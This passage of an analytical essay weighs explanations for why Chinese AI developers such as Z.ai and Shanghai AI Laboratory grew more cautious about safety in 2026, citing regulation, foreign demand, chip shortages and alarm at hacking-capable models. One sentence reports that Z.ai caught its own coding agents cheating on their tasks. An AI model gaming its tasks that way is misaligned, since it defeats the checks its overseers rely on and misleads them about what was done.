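Regulation explains the companies' political tests well but only partly explains Z.ai's delay. In August 2026 no known Chinese rule required a company to withhold a model's weights because the model was good at hacking. But the cabinet had called for a testing regime six weeks earlier, and newspapers reported in July that Beijing was considering limits on exports of advanced models. Z.ai may have wanted to look responsible before officials decided how strict to be. Tang and other Chinese entrepreneurs also remember the government's crackdown on technology companies in 2020 and 2021.

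Much of what Shanghai AI Laboratory does follows from its mandate as a state laboratory. Because it has government support, it can publish alarming results about AI with less worry about losing customers than a start-up would have. Zhou also chairs a national working group on AI safety standards. At its first meeting, on 31 March 2026, he called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring whether countries could recognise each other's test results (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*). Foreign contact seems to have shaped how the laboratory does work that the state wanted done.

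Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to satisfy foreign customers and regulators. Graylin reports that foreign demand has become their main source of growth, because customers at home pay little for text models. The European Union's rules on the most powerful models apply to Chinese developers too. In May 2026 Inferential Gap predicted that several of these developers would rush to comply before enforcement began in August. If they did, there is little public evidence of it. Seeking foreign users can also work against safety, since releasing model weights for free is one of the best ways for a Chinese developer to win them.

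Chinese developers prefer to blame their weak safety record on a shortage of chips. According to Lawfare, a group of American visitors to China found that nearly every researcher they met complained of too little computing power. Several people told Graylin that companies short of chips are more likely to cut corners. Large-scale safety work does require chips. For some launches, OpenAI has used up to 16 percent of the computing power on a system that checks the model's use against its safety policies. But Chinese companies want Washington to lift its export controls, so they have a reason to emphasize the shortage. The shortage also cannot explain why a company has not written a safety framework or published the results it already has.

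Alarm at recent models is the explanation that best fits the timing. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and at first gave it only to trusted defenders. In his letter three months later, Tang mentioned leading models whose developers had delayed full release because of the risks. Z.ai had also caught its own coding agents cheating on their tasks. It then found that GLM-5.3's hacking ability had grown faster than expected and gave security partners early access, much as Anthropic had.

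Z.ai may well have been copying Anthropic, but it could have learned what Anthropic was doing from the news. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has also begun to speak publicly about safety testing and responsible release. ByteDance set up a safety department in the autumn, and Moonshot curbed the use of Kimi for cyberattacks, although neither has had as much known contact with foreign safety researchers as Z.ai. These companies have very different histories but became more cautious within a few months of each other, so a shared scare is a more likely cause than their separate conversations with foreigners. Earlier contact may still have helped Z.ai's leaders decide how to respond.
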